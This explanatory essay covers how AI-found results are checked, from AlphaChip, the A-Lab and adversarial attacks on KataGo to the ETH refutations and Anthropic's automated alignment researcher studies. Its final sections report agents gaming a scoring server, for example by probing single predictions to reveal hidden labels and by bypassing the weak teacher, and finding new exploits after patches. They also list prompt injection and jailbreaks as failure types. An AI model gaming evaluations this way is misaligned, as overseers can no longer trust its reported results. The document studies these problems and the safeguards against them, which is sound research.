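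*Nature* removed its warning in September 2024 and published an addendum that supplied missing details, including the use of starting positions. Goldie and colleagues quote an email in which a senior editor told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". So the journal had reviewed the paper a second time and left its claims in place. But the addendum did not include the TPU blocks, so outsiders still could not repeat the main comparison.

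In November 2024, *Communications of the ACM* published Markov's revised critique, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. Goldie and colleagues accused him of failing to disclose that he had co-written *Stronger Baselines* and that his employer, Synopsys, sells competing design software. The 2023 preprint did name his employer. Wikipedia's *AlphaChip (controversy)* reports that by 2026 the ACM, which publishes the magazine, had attached an expression of concern to the article and was investigating its content and disclosures.

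Most of the main participants had a stake in the outcome. Cheng and Kahng, for example, had helped create RePlAce, an academic placement program that the *Nature* paper claimed to beat. These connections are a reason to prefer evidence that anyone can reproduce, but they do not show that a result is wrong.

### Google's objections to the 2023 comparison

Goldie and colleagues argue that Cheng's group did not test the method described in *Nature*. Their main objection is that the group left out pre-training, practice on earlier blocks that is meant to make AlphaChip better and faster on new ones. They compare this to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had not trained on any games of Go. AlphaChip had 48 hours of pre-training for the main results in *Nature*. On an open processor design called Ariane, a version without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the results that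 the pre-trained version reached in six.

The San Diego group had also used much less computing power than the *Nature* team. It ran 26 programs instead of 512 to collect experience for training AlphaChip, and used eight graphics processors instead of 16. Goldie and colleagues examined the four training records the group had published and concluded that training had stopped too early in every case.

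They also objected to the test chips. The San Diego group had used 45- and 12-nanometre technology, while the TPU blocks were below 7 nanometres, where wiring becomes congested at lower densities. Although the designs were supposed to be open, Goldie and colleagues said they had asked more than ten times for the exact circuit files without receiving them.

These were good reasons to doubt that the 2023 results applied to AlphaChip at its best. But the argument about pre-training was less clear than the comparison with AlphaGo suggests. According to Google's own instructions for the Ariane example, training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the published ones. Resolving the dispute required a new test with Google's trained model.

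### A second test with Google's trained model

In August 2024 Google released a version of AlphaChip pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. The San Diego group used it in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. They ran 256 experience collectors, doubled the recommended length of training and repeated runs that failed. They kept eight graphics processors, citing a Google paper that recommended this setup. They also improved their simulated annealing, which now ran 80 searches in parallel and periodically replaced the weaker ones with copies of the best eight.

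The new tests included an academic model of 7-nanometre technology. The table gives the metres of wire in the finished layouts, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Ariane | BlackParrot | MemPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 1.01 | 8.88 | 27.2 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.89 | 7.27 | 26.9 |
| RePlAce | 0.92 | 6.72 | 26.2 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 0.84 | 6.10 | 23.3 |
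| Human experts | 1.18 | 6.52 | 24.6 |

The commercial tool used the least wire in eight of the nine combinations of design and technology. Simulated annealing used less wire than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven and had a lower proxy cost in six. However, AlphaChip had less severe timing problems than simulated annealing in more than half of the tests, and it used less wire than the human experts on the smallest design, Ariane, in two of the three technologies.

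AlphaChip also needed far more computing. For BlackParrot in 45-nanometre technology, it ran for 64 hours on a large cluster, while simulated annealing took about 11 hours on one server and the commercial tool took about 20 minutes. The human experts took less than 12 hours for each design.

The same BlackParrot test shows that the proxy can mislead. With both weights at 0.5, AlphaChip's layout had a proxy cost of 0.066 + 0.5 × 0.755 + 0.5 × 1.053 = 0.970. The commercial tool's layout had a worse cost, 1.024, but needed only 23.1 metres of wire when finished, against 33.2 for AlphaChip's. Among 30 layouts of Ariane with low proxy costs, the correlation (Kendall's τ) between cost and wire was 0.40, which means that the layout with the lower cost had less wire in about 70 per cent of pairs. For the worst timing violation, τ was only 0.05, barely better than chance. Goldie and colleagues had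 criticised an earlier version of this analysis for leaving out layouts with high costs, and a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. But a designer choosing between good layouts needs the proxy to work within that range.

The San Diego group's poor results could have come from running AlphaChip incorrectly. To check, the group ran it on the one 7-nanometre example Google had published, another version of Ariane, and reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than Google's published 0.787. Simulated annealing reached 0.750. On a version of the same design four times as large, AlphaChip could not learn from scratch, but it could learn when it started from Google's pre-trained model. Pre-training therefore matters, as Google had said, at least for large designs. Simulated annealing still did slightly better on this design, and took 10 hours rather than 189.

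Cheng and colleagues also no longer supported one of their earlier criticisms. In the new version, meaningless starting positions no longer made AlphaChip's layouts worse. Goldie and colleagues had reported the same result for a TPU block.

These tests answer most of Google's objections, but they assess the method in the *Nature* paper. Google's current version can use a newer program, DREAMPlace, to position the standard cells, but the San Diego group left that option out of the main comparison. Google's engineers may also have better-trained models than the one the company released.

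### Layouts in Google's own chips

Google's strongest evidence is that its engineers keep choosing AlphaChip's layouts. Goldie and colleagues give the number that went into each chip at tape-out, the point when a finished design goes to the factory:

| Chip | Date | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 |
| Trillium (TPU) | October 2022 | 25 |

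Google also adopted seven AlphaChip layouts for its Axion processors in 2024, and the chip company MediaTek said it had extended the method for its own designs. The TPU team has little reason to accept inferior layouts to protect a research paper, because the chips are central to Google's business. According to Goldie and colleagues, winning the team's trust took a long time, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the measurements.

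The finished chips show that the layouts work in demanding products. They cannot show that another method would have done worse, because nobody builds the same TPU twice with different layouts. The team repeatedly chose AlphaChip's layouts, which is some evidence that they beat the alternatives it had tried on those blocks. Outsiders cannot tell how strong this evidence is, because Google has not published the rejected layouts or said how much effort went into the alternatives.

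Google directly compared AlphaChip with commercial tools in May 2020. Engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced each one, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. The test was well designed and used the chips Google cares about. But the company has not released the layouts, and says its software licences prohibit it from publishing comparisons with the commercial tools. Google's engineers therefore have much better grounds for confidence in the result than outsiders do.

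Both sets of results could be right. AlphaChip may do well on TPU blocks, which resemble those it was trained on, and badly on open designs that differ from its training blocks. Google could test this by publishing results on shared designs. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reports that the magazine asked Google for such results in 2024 and did not get them. Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, told the magazine that if AlphaChip worked, Google could run the public tests itself and astonish everyone.

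The dispute remained open in 2026. According to Wikipedia, Google had still not published results on common public tests, and no peer-reviewed paper had independently confirmed the *Nature* results.

### The A-Lab's 41 materials

Outsiders could examine another disputed discovery more directly because the researchers had published their measurements. In November 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 new materials in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Researchers had chosen the 58 because calculations predicted they would be stable.

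The A-Lab chose recipes using models trained on published research. Robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and measured the products with X-rays. Each crystalline material scatters X-rays into a characteristic pattern of peaks, and software compared the product's pattern with the one expected for the target. If too little of the product matched, the A-Lab tried another recipe. It counted an attempt as a success when the target made up most of the product.

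The same analysis therefore guided the search and was used to judge the results. Within days of publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the analysis. He then worked with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton University to review every product. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

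Some of the software's fits to the X-ray data were poor. A subtler problem was disorder in the arrangement of atoms. Calculations may predict a crystal in which two metals occupy separate, regularly alternating positions. If the metals instead share those positions at random, the crystal is a different, disordered material, which chemists may have known for decades. Both versions can produce nearly the same strong peaks, but the ordered one should also produce some weaker peaks, so a chemist would look for those before announcing a new material. Leeman and colleagues judged that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials.

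Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the A-Lab's software, but defended the paper as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. The critics disputed the claim in the paper's title that the products were novel, but not that the robots had planned and carried out experiments for 17 days. *Nature* had neither corrected nor retracted the paper when the critique appeared in a journal in March 2024.

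Rerunning the A-Lab's software on the same data would have reproduced its mistakes. The chemists found them by applying knowledge the software lacked, and they didn't have to remake any of the materials.

### KataGo and the opponents that looked for its weaknesses

KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, had a much stronger record than AlphaChip or the A-Lab. It was better than the best human professionals, and anyone could check this by playing it. But Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97 per cent of games, as they reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022.

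Researchers trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarded it for winning. The opponent could consult KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it learned to exploit that program's mistakes rather than to play Go well. An early version won by getting KataGo to end games too soon under a strict scoring rule. Go players objected that this was a technicality. The researchers then stopped KataGo from making that mistake and trained another opponent, which found a real weakness in KataGo's play.

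In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new opponent let KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring from outside. Most amateurs would have seen the danger, but KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and lost a large part of the board at once.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the strategy and, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo. The strategy also worked against other leading Go programs.

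KataGo's earlier results were genuine, but good players do not normally try to build such rings, so even millions of ordinary games had rarely tested whether KataGo could handle them. Durán and Formanek would count a long record of success as evidence that a method is reliable. KataGo's record was good evidence that it was reliable against ordinary opponents, but very poor evidence that it would be against someone searching for its mistakes.

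Later defences helped only in part. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new opponents against each defended program. KataGo's developers had added examples of the ring attack to its training, but a new opponent still won 91 per cent of games. The researchers then alternated for nine rounds between training attackers and training KataGo to resist them, and the next attacker won 81 per cent. They also built a Go program around a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was to blame, and an attacker won 78 per cent of games against it.

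Some of the defended programs resisted the attacks they had trained against, but most of the new opponents won with variations on the same ring. A test that used only the training attacks would have made the problem look solved.

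## What understanding adds after a result is accepted

KataGo was already better than the best professionals when researchers discovered that it misjudged rings of stones. If people had known how its network decides that a group is safe, they might have found the weakness without training an opponent to look for it. Even when a result has passed much stricter checks, an explanation can expose errors the checks missed, show where the result stops working, let people use the idea elsewhere, and satisfy curiosity about why it is true.

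### A hypothesis falls and simpler proofs follow

3-SAT is a satisfiability problem, like the one behind the Pythagorean triples result, in which each condition involves at most three variables. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of true and false values. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. This is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). If it is true, better algorithms might reduce the exponent, but not below cn.

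On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm, found by its AI, that takes about 2^(C × n × log log n / √log n) steps, where C is a constant. The exponent is a fraction of n that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so ETH is false. The fraction shrinks very slowly, and if C were 1, it would be about 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰. The next day Anthropic published a refutation of ETH found by an internal Claude model, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies also produced Lean proofs.

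By 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow approved of their decision to aim for simplicity rather than the fastest algorithm. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a proof that they call elementary and self-contained. It is 18 pages long, compared with about sixty for OpenAI's. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own but that they had used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore constructions, so AI helped people to explain the result as well as to find it.

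### Counting with a dial

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the method in the main part of OpenAI's paper to readers who know only school algebra. An appendix uses a different method to reach the best running time. The algorithm in the main part counts the choices that meet every condition, which also shows whether any exist.

Counting would be much easier if the variables fell into two groups and no condition involved both. With 100 variables in two groups of 50, one could count each group separately and multiply the results, which means trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ choices instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard problems don't split like this, so OpenAI's method introduces an adjustable number, T. At T = 0 the problem is the original one, and at certain other values it almost splits. The total is a polynomial in T, so the algorithm can work out the polynomial at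 the easy values and use it to find the total at T = 0.

Take three variables, x, y and z, each equal to 1 for true or 0 for false, and two conditions, "x or y" and "y or z". Five of the eight choices meet both. The conditions share y, so the problem does not split. Now replace y in the second condition with (1 − T)y + Tz. Score a condition "a or b" as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it fails, and which still gives a number when a is something in between. Then multiply the two scores for each choice and add up the eight results:

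- If z = 1, the second condition always scores 1, and three of the four choices of x and y meet the first. These contribute 3.
- If z = 0, the second condition scores (1 − T)y. Only the two choices with y = 1 count, and they contribute 2(1 − T).

The total is 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second condition involves only z, so the problem splits into a part with three solutions and a part with one, giving a total of 3 × 1 = 3. Because the line has a slope of −2, the total at T = 0 is 3 + 2 = 5, the correct count.

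In a large problem, finding the slope takes a lot of computation because it mixes variables from different groups again. The groups also cannot separate completely, because conditions may still use a few totals from other groups, such as how many of a group's variables are true. The algorithm has to go through every combination of those totals. The hard part of the proof is choosing the groups, totals and dial settings so that the whole computation takes far fewer than 2ⁿ steps.

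### What a reader can catch after the checker

Lean had already checked the steps of the formal proof, so people had less to look for than the referees of the Kepler proof did, but they still had to compare the formal statement with the paper. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a slightly slower running time than the paper gives. This weaker version is enough to refute ETH. Only the written argument supports the paper's exact running time, and OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study that argument.

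People who understand a result catch more errors when the original check was weaker. Chemists later rejected products that the A-Lab's software had accepted, because they knew how disordered crystals show up in X-ray data. Experts on the unit distance problem told Scientific American that OpenAI's result would have been less convincing if people had not cleaned up the model's argument.

Someone can also check a proof thoroughly without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls being asked as a graduate student in 1985 to read a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad. He worked through the notation and the probabilities until he believed he had checked every step. But when his adviser, Michael Sipser, asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow had none. He says he really understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof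 of it.

### Where the algorithm stops helping

The Lean proofs establish what happens as n grows without limit, but not whether the algorithm is useful in practice. Szeider worked through the choices in OpenAI's paper and found that even the better of its two algorithms is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer variables and clauses (conditions) than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On real problems, it is therefore no faster than trying every possibility.

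*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) went through Anthropic's construction piece by piece to test whether better tuning could bring the threshold down to a practical size. For problems with as many conditions as variables, the improvements reduced the size at which the proved running time beats the best known methods from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions to about 2⁴²⁰. For 3-SAT in general, the estimated threshold fell from about 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion variables to about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion, which is still far too large to be useful.

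Majdoddin then proved a limit for a whole family of algorithms that includes Anthropic's. If we ignore smaller terms in the running time, no algorithm in the family can beat the best known methods on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, however well someone tunes it, so a practical algorithm would need a new idea. OpenAI's method is outside this family, but Dias and Lima found limits for one form of it, which they could prove only by knowing how the algorithm works. In the dial construction, the weight of y in the altered condition starts at 1 and has to reach 0 to cut the link. A polynomial that starts at 1 can be zero at only a few settings, so a badly tangled problem cannot split at all the settings the method needs.

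According to Fortnow, the algorithm offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

### Using the result and using the idea

Researchers had used ETH to argue that hundreds of other problems have no fast algorithm. Its failure removes the support for those conclusions but doesn't make them false. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) restored most of that support with an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990 that no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero.

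The new algorithms do not contradict SH. Their exponent is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of n, but it is also eventually larger than n^0.99 or n^0.999. Brunner and colleagues proved that the usual way of deriving lower bounds from ETH still works with SH, though the resulting bounds are slightly weaker. For example, ETH implied that the exponent for finding a round trip through every point of a network drawn without crossing lines must grow at least in proportion to √n. SH implies that it must grow faster than any fixed power of n below one half, such as n^0.49.

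To do this, Brunner and colleagues needed the running time of the new algorithms but not the idea behind them. Much of mathematics works this way, since people can use a proved theorem without having read its proof.

Majdoddin used the idea itself, changing Anthropic's method slightly so that it counts how many choices meet exactly one condition, exactly two, and so on. This gives a faster algorithm for meeting as many conditions as possible when they cannot all be met, provided the problem is very large and has few conditions per variable. It refutes a second hypothesis, that no such algorithm exists. Majdoddin points out that this refutation already followed from either company's result by an older argument, so knowing the idea mainly provided a direct method.

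It also gives researchers some reason to trust SH. Majdoddin showed that one restricted class of these algorithms can never be fast enough to refute it. The reassurance is modest because someone may find a different approach, and computer scientists had relied on ETH for 27 years.

### Tao's ordering and the four colour theorem

In a post on 20 November 2026, Terence Tao compared three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had digested them. According to Torres's summary, the most digested was a readable proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up. A readable but incomplete argument for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force came second, and the Riemann proof, which then existed only in Lean, came last.

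A proof that is easier to understand is not necessarily more certain. The maintainers of Lean certified the Riemann proof within a day, while the Navier–Stokes argument was easier to read but still had gaps. Torres also reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the Riemann proof to stand but thought it would take years to distil its ideas. Sernau's much shorter code made that task smaller, but a reader can follow all 76,000 lines step by step and still not grasp the ideas, like Fortnow with Håstad's manuscript.

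ETH went from announcement to simpler proofs in two days, but the four colour theorem still has no short proof after fifty years. Even the version that Gonthier formalised consists of hundreds of cases with no single reason behind them. Perhaps a short explanation exists and nobody has found it. There may also be none, in which case people who refuse to accept results without one would have to give up some true theorems.

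### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can sometimes learn from a machine that cannot explain itself. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues reported in the journal *PNAS* that they had extracted chess concepts from DeepMind's AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters.

The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the activations of AlphaZero's network. They looked for directions that scored positions on its preferred lines of play higher than positions on lines it had rejected. They then tested whether each concept was teachable by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept if the weaker version became better at choosing the stronger version's moves. To test whether a concept was new, they compared AlphaZero's games with those of strong human players and kept concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than the human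 games.

The four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and continuations for those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in sixteen. The study also had no comparison group that solved both sets without the lesson, so practice or differences in difficulty between the sets may explain part of the gain. The study does suggest that people can learn some of what AlphaZero knows. But the grandmasters learned from examples rather than stated principles, and the test measured only whether they could find AlphaZero's moves, not whether they could say why the moves were good or whether they won more games afterwards.

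### Is a reliable answer enough?

The American mathematician William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that the aim of mathematics is human understanding. He thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof arose mainly because people who knew the theorem was true still wanted to understand it, and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness.

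Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. Early on, he proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, but wrote them up in a way that others found hard to absorb. Mathematicians began to leave the field, although it still had many good problems. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people how he thought, and many of them went on to prove theorems of their own. If he was right about the cause, many correct results that few people understand could leave a field with fewer people able to extend it, which is a serious concern when a company releases hundreds of AI proofs at once.

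Durán and Formanek's reliabilism, by contrast, lets people believe the output of a reliable process without following its steps. Mathematicians already do something similar. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result about checking proofs by sampling small parts of them, even after hearing its authors speak. He relied on them and on others who had, he hoped, read the paper. Acceptance by several independent checkers is a better reason to believe a proof than this kind of trust. Readers can also feel that they understand a proof that is wrong, as Kempe's readers did for eleven years.

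Thurston's argument is about what mathematicians should aim for, so it can be right even if a checked proof is enough to justify belief. Someone who only wants to cite a theorem needs only reliability, because a theorem includes the conditions under which it holds. Passing a set of tests doesn't establish the conditions under which a circuit or a neural network will work. Thompson learned that his evolved circuit was unreliable on other chips only by trying it on them.

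## How AI-found alignment methods have been tested

Like Thompson's circuit, an alignment technique that works in one setting may fail in another, so researchers have to test it wherever they want to use it. Two studies from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, published in April and August 2026, tested techniques devised by AI agents called automated alignment researchers (AARs). An AAR proposes a technique, writes the code, trains a model with it, reads the score and tries again.

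### Weak teachers and strong students

People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do, and some of the feedback they give will then be wrong. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by training a strong model on examples that a weaker model has labeled, with some mistakes. The researchers know the correct labels, so they can measure how well the strong model does on a separate test.

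The strong model might simply learn its teacher's mistakes. But it may already know a lot about the task from earlier training, so imperfect labels could be enough to show it what people want. The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's test score, "student" is the strong model's score after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after learning from correct labels.

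Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of the test questions right, and the strong model would get 80 per cent if trained on correct labels. If training on the teacher's labels brings the strong model to 64.6 per cent, the PGR is 4.6/20, or 0.23. If it brings the model to 79.4 per cent, the PGR is 19.4/20, or 0.97. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student which imitated its teacher perfectly, including its errors, would score 0. Even with a PGR of 0.97, the strong model in this example still gets about a fifth of the questions wrong.

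### Nine agents and two researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine AARs, each a copy of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the student had four billion.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The AARs started with the code for these methods and reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

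The gap is large, but the contest was uneven. Two people have at most 336 hours between them in a week. They were also adjusting known methods, while the AARs were free to invent new ones and could have their attempts scored without limit.

The AARs shared results and code through a forum. They did best when each started in a different, vaguely described direction, such as reweighting the data. Without these hints they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their performance gap recovered (PGR) was still almost three times the human figure. Prescribing a fixed workflow made the results worse. AARs without one tended to run a small experiment first and start full training only if it worked.

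### Choosing examples by "overlap density"

Most of the techniques that Wen and colleagues describe are fairly intuitive, but they call one, Overlap Density, "alien". It reached a PGR of 0.75.

Some of the teacher's labels are wrong, so it helps to train the student only on labels that are probably right. The technique can't look at the correct labels. Instead it uses the way the strong model represents the data. The strong model turns each example into a long list of numbers, and examples it treats as similar get similar lists. The technique then scores each example on four points:

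- whether a simple formula, fitted to other examples, can predict the teacher's label from the strong model's numbers
- how many of the most similar examples have the same label
- how many similar examples there are
- whether the teacher was fairly sure of its label, but not completely sure

It adds up the four results, keeps the better half of the examples and trains the strong model on those.

Suppose the teacher preferred the first reply in one example. If it also preferred the first reply in nine of the ten most similar examples, its label fits a pattern that the strong model can recognise. If it did so in only one of the ten, the label is more likely to be a mistake. The last point is included because a completely confident teacher may be relying on a superficial shortcut.

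A person can follow this and also see where it might fail. For example, if the teacher always preferred longer replies, its mistakes would be consistent across similar examples, and the technique could keep them.

### Trying the techniques elsewhere

Wen and colleagues applied two of the techniques found on the chat task to two new tasks, judging whether solutions to maths problems were correct and whether pieces of code were correct. They allowed themselves to adjust the techniques' settings but not to add or remove parts. The best technique reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was about double the best human-tuned result. The other technique reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

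Wen and colleagues also tried a technique at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The technique estimates how often the teacher is wrong in different kinds of cases, then corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the strong model's guesses. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the strong model's guesses too crudely, by making it choose between two letters without any reasoning, but they haven't tested this.

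According to the technical report, the production trial used a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, and other methods had scored higher. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the technique that reached 0.97, which nobody has reported trying at production scale. Anthropic's summary, however, describes the trial as a test of the AARs' most effective method.

### How the agents exploited the scoring

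The researchers had removed the correct labels from the AARs' computers. An AAR could send predictions to a server an unlimited number of times, and the server returned only a score. Some AARs trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation. Some changed a single prediction and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label for that question.

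On maths and coding tasks, AARs found ways to avoid using the weak teacher. They noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct. For code, they ran the programs against tests, or worked out which AI model had written each program and which models were usually right. Because of these shortcuts, the researchers used only the chat task for the main search.

The researchers had not predicted these exploits, and when they patched the setup, the AARs found other ways around it. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very low, around ten in hundreds of hours. At any practical limit, the AARs used their submissions more carefully and returned to the same exploits. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

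Unlimited scoring probably also inflated the 0.97 somewhat, even if the winner broke no rules, because the AARs were choosing techniques by their results on the test questions. CASP's competitors, by contrast, get no scores until they have submitted their predictions.

Wen and colleagues included test questions from different sources than the training questions, which is a common way to detect shortcuts. This didn't detect the shortcuts in maths and coding, because they worked on the test questions too. A rule such as "choose the most common answer" can work on any set of maths problems that comes with many proposed solutions. The researchers therefore recommend testing AAR techniques on entirely new datasets, as they did with the two techniques they moved from chat to maths and coding.

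### Safeguards in the August study

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AARs the more practical job of training small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure. Five AARs, now copies of Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for about 30 minutes.

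The AARs had three to five benchmarks to improve for each behaviour. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the technique had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. If a technique closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.4. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, the geometric mean is 0, however well it does on the others.

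In a separate experiment, one team of AARs worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. The team had only one benchmark to improve. Its best technique closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 per cent on a second, and it worsened performance on a third. It also closed 69 per cent on the benchmark that served as the hidden test in the main runs, so the technique would have looked general if that had been the only hidden test.

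As another safeguard, the researchers kept one benchmark for each behaviour hidden on a part of the computer that the AARs had no permission to read. Some of these hidden tests differed more from the training benchmarks than others. The hallucination test used a different dataset, while the power-seeking test used new games from a benchmark the AARs were already trying to improve scores on.

Before training a model, an AAR had to write a short paper describing its technique, reasoning, training data and settings, but no results. The system froze this text so the AAR could not change its reasoning to fit the score. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 then read the code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. A further check compared the code with the paper. Because the reviewer and the AAR were the same model, they could share blind spots. *Automated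 alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute, raises this risk.

Chen and colleagues also tested the chosen techniques on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and with Petri, an auditing tool. In Petri, an auditor model invents a situation and talks to the model under test, and a judge model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge. The researchers told it which behaviour to look for, whereas investigators in an auditing game have to find a flaw that someone has hidden in a model.

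### What the capability filter let through

A model can look safer because it has become less capable overall, so the researchers also tested each trained model on general knowledge, school maths and following instructions. They rejected a technique if the model had clearly got worse at any of these.

The filter was loose. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 percentage points before the filter rejected it. All ten winning models scored lower on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. One model also lost 10 points on maths. No single drop was statistically significant, but lower scores on following instructions in all ten models are hard to attribute to chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the filter rules out a collapse in abilities but does not show that they were unchanged.

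In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic announced that the fixes came "without degrading capabilities". The first version of the paper, which had the same title, also claimed to preserve general capability. The revised version makes two changes that fit the evidence better: it claims only to have "largely" preserved general capability, and its new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

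### Results on the ten failures

The table gives the combined score of the winning technique for each behaviour, measured on the benchmarks the AARs were trying to improve.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately treats as false, under pressure | 82% |
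| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
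| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The AARs worked on five different models, so these figures don't show which behaviours are hardest to fix in general.

On the hidden benchmarks, the top technique on the AARs' leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The gains also held on the larger models, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters. The researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading techniques to test on the larger models and in the Petri audits, so only Petri was still a fresh test. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost all of the audits.

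For two of the behaviours, the researchers also audited techniques from lower down the leaderboard. Lower scores are safer:

| Technique audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Techniques halfway up the leaderboard had already produced nearly all of the improvement. Chen and colleagues say they can't tell whether the later gains were specific to the benchmarks or such small models could not get much safer. On deception, a technique with a barely positive benchmark score left the model behaving worse than before training.

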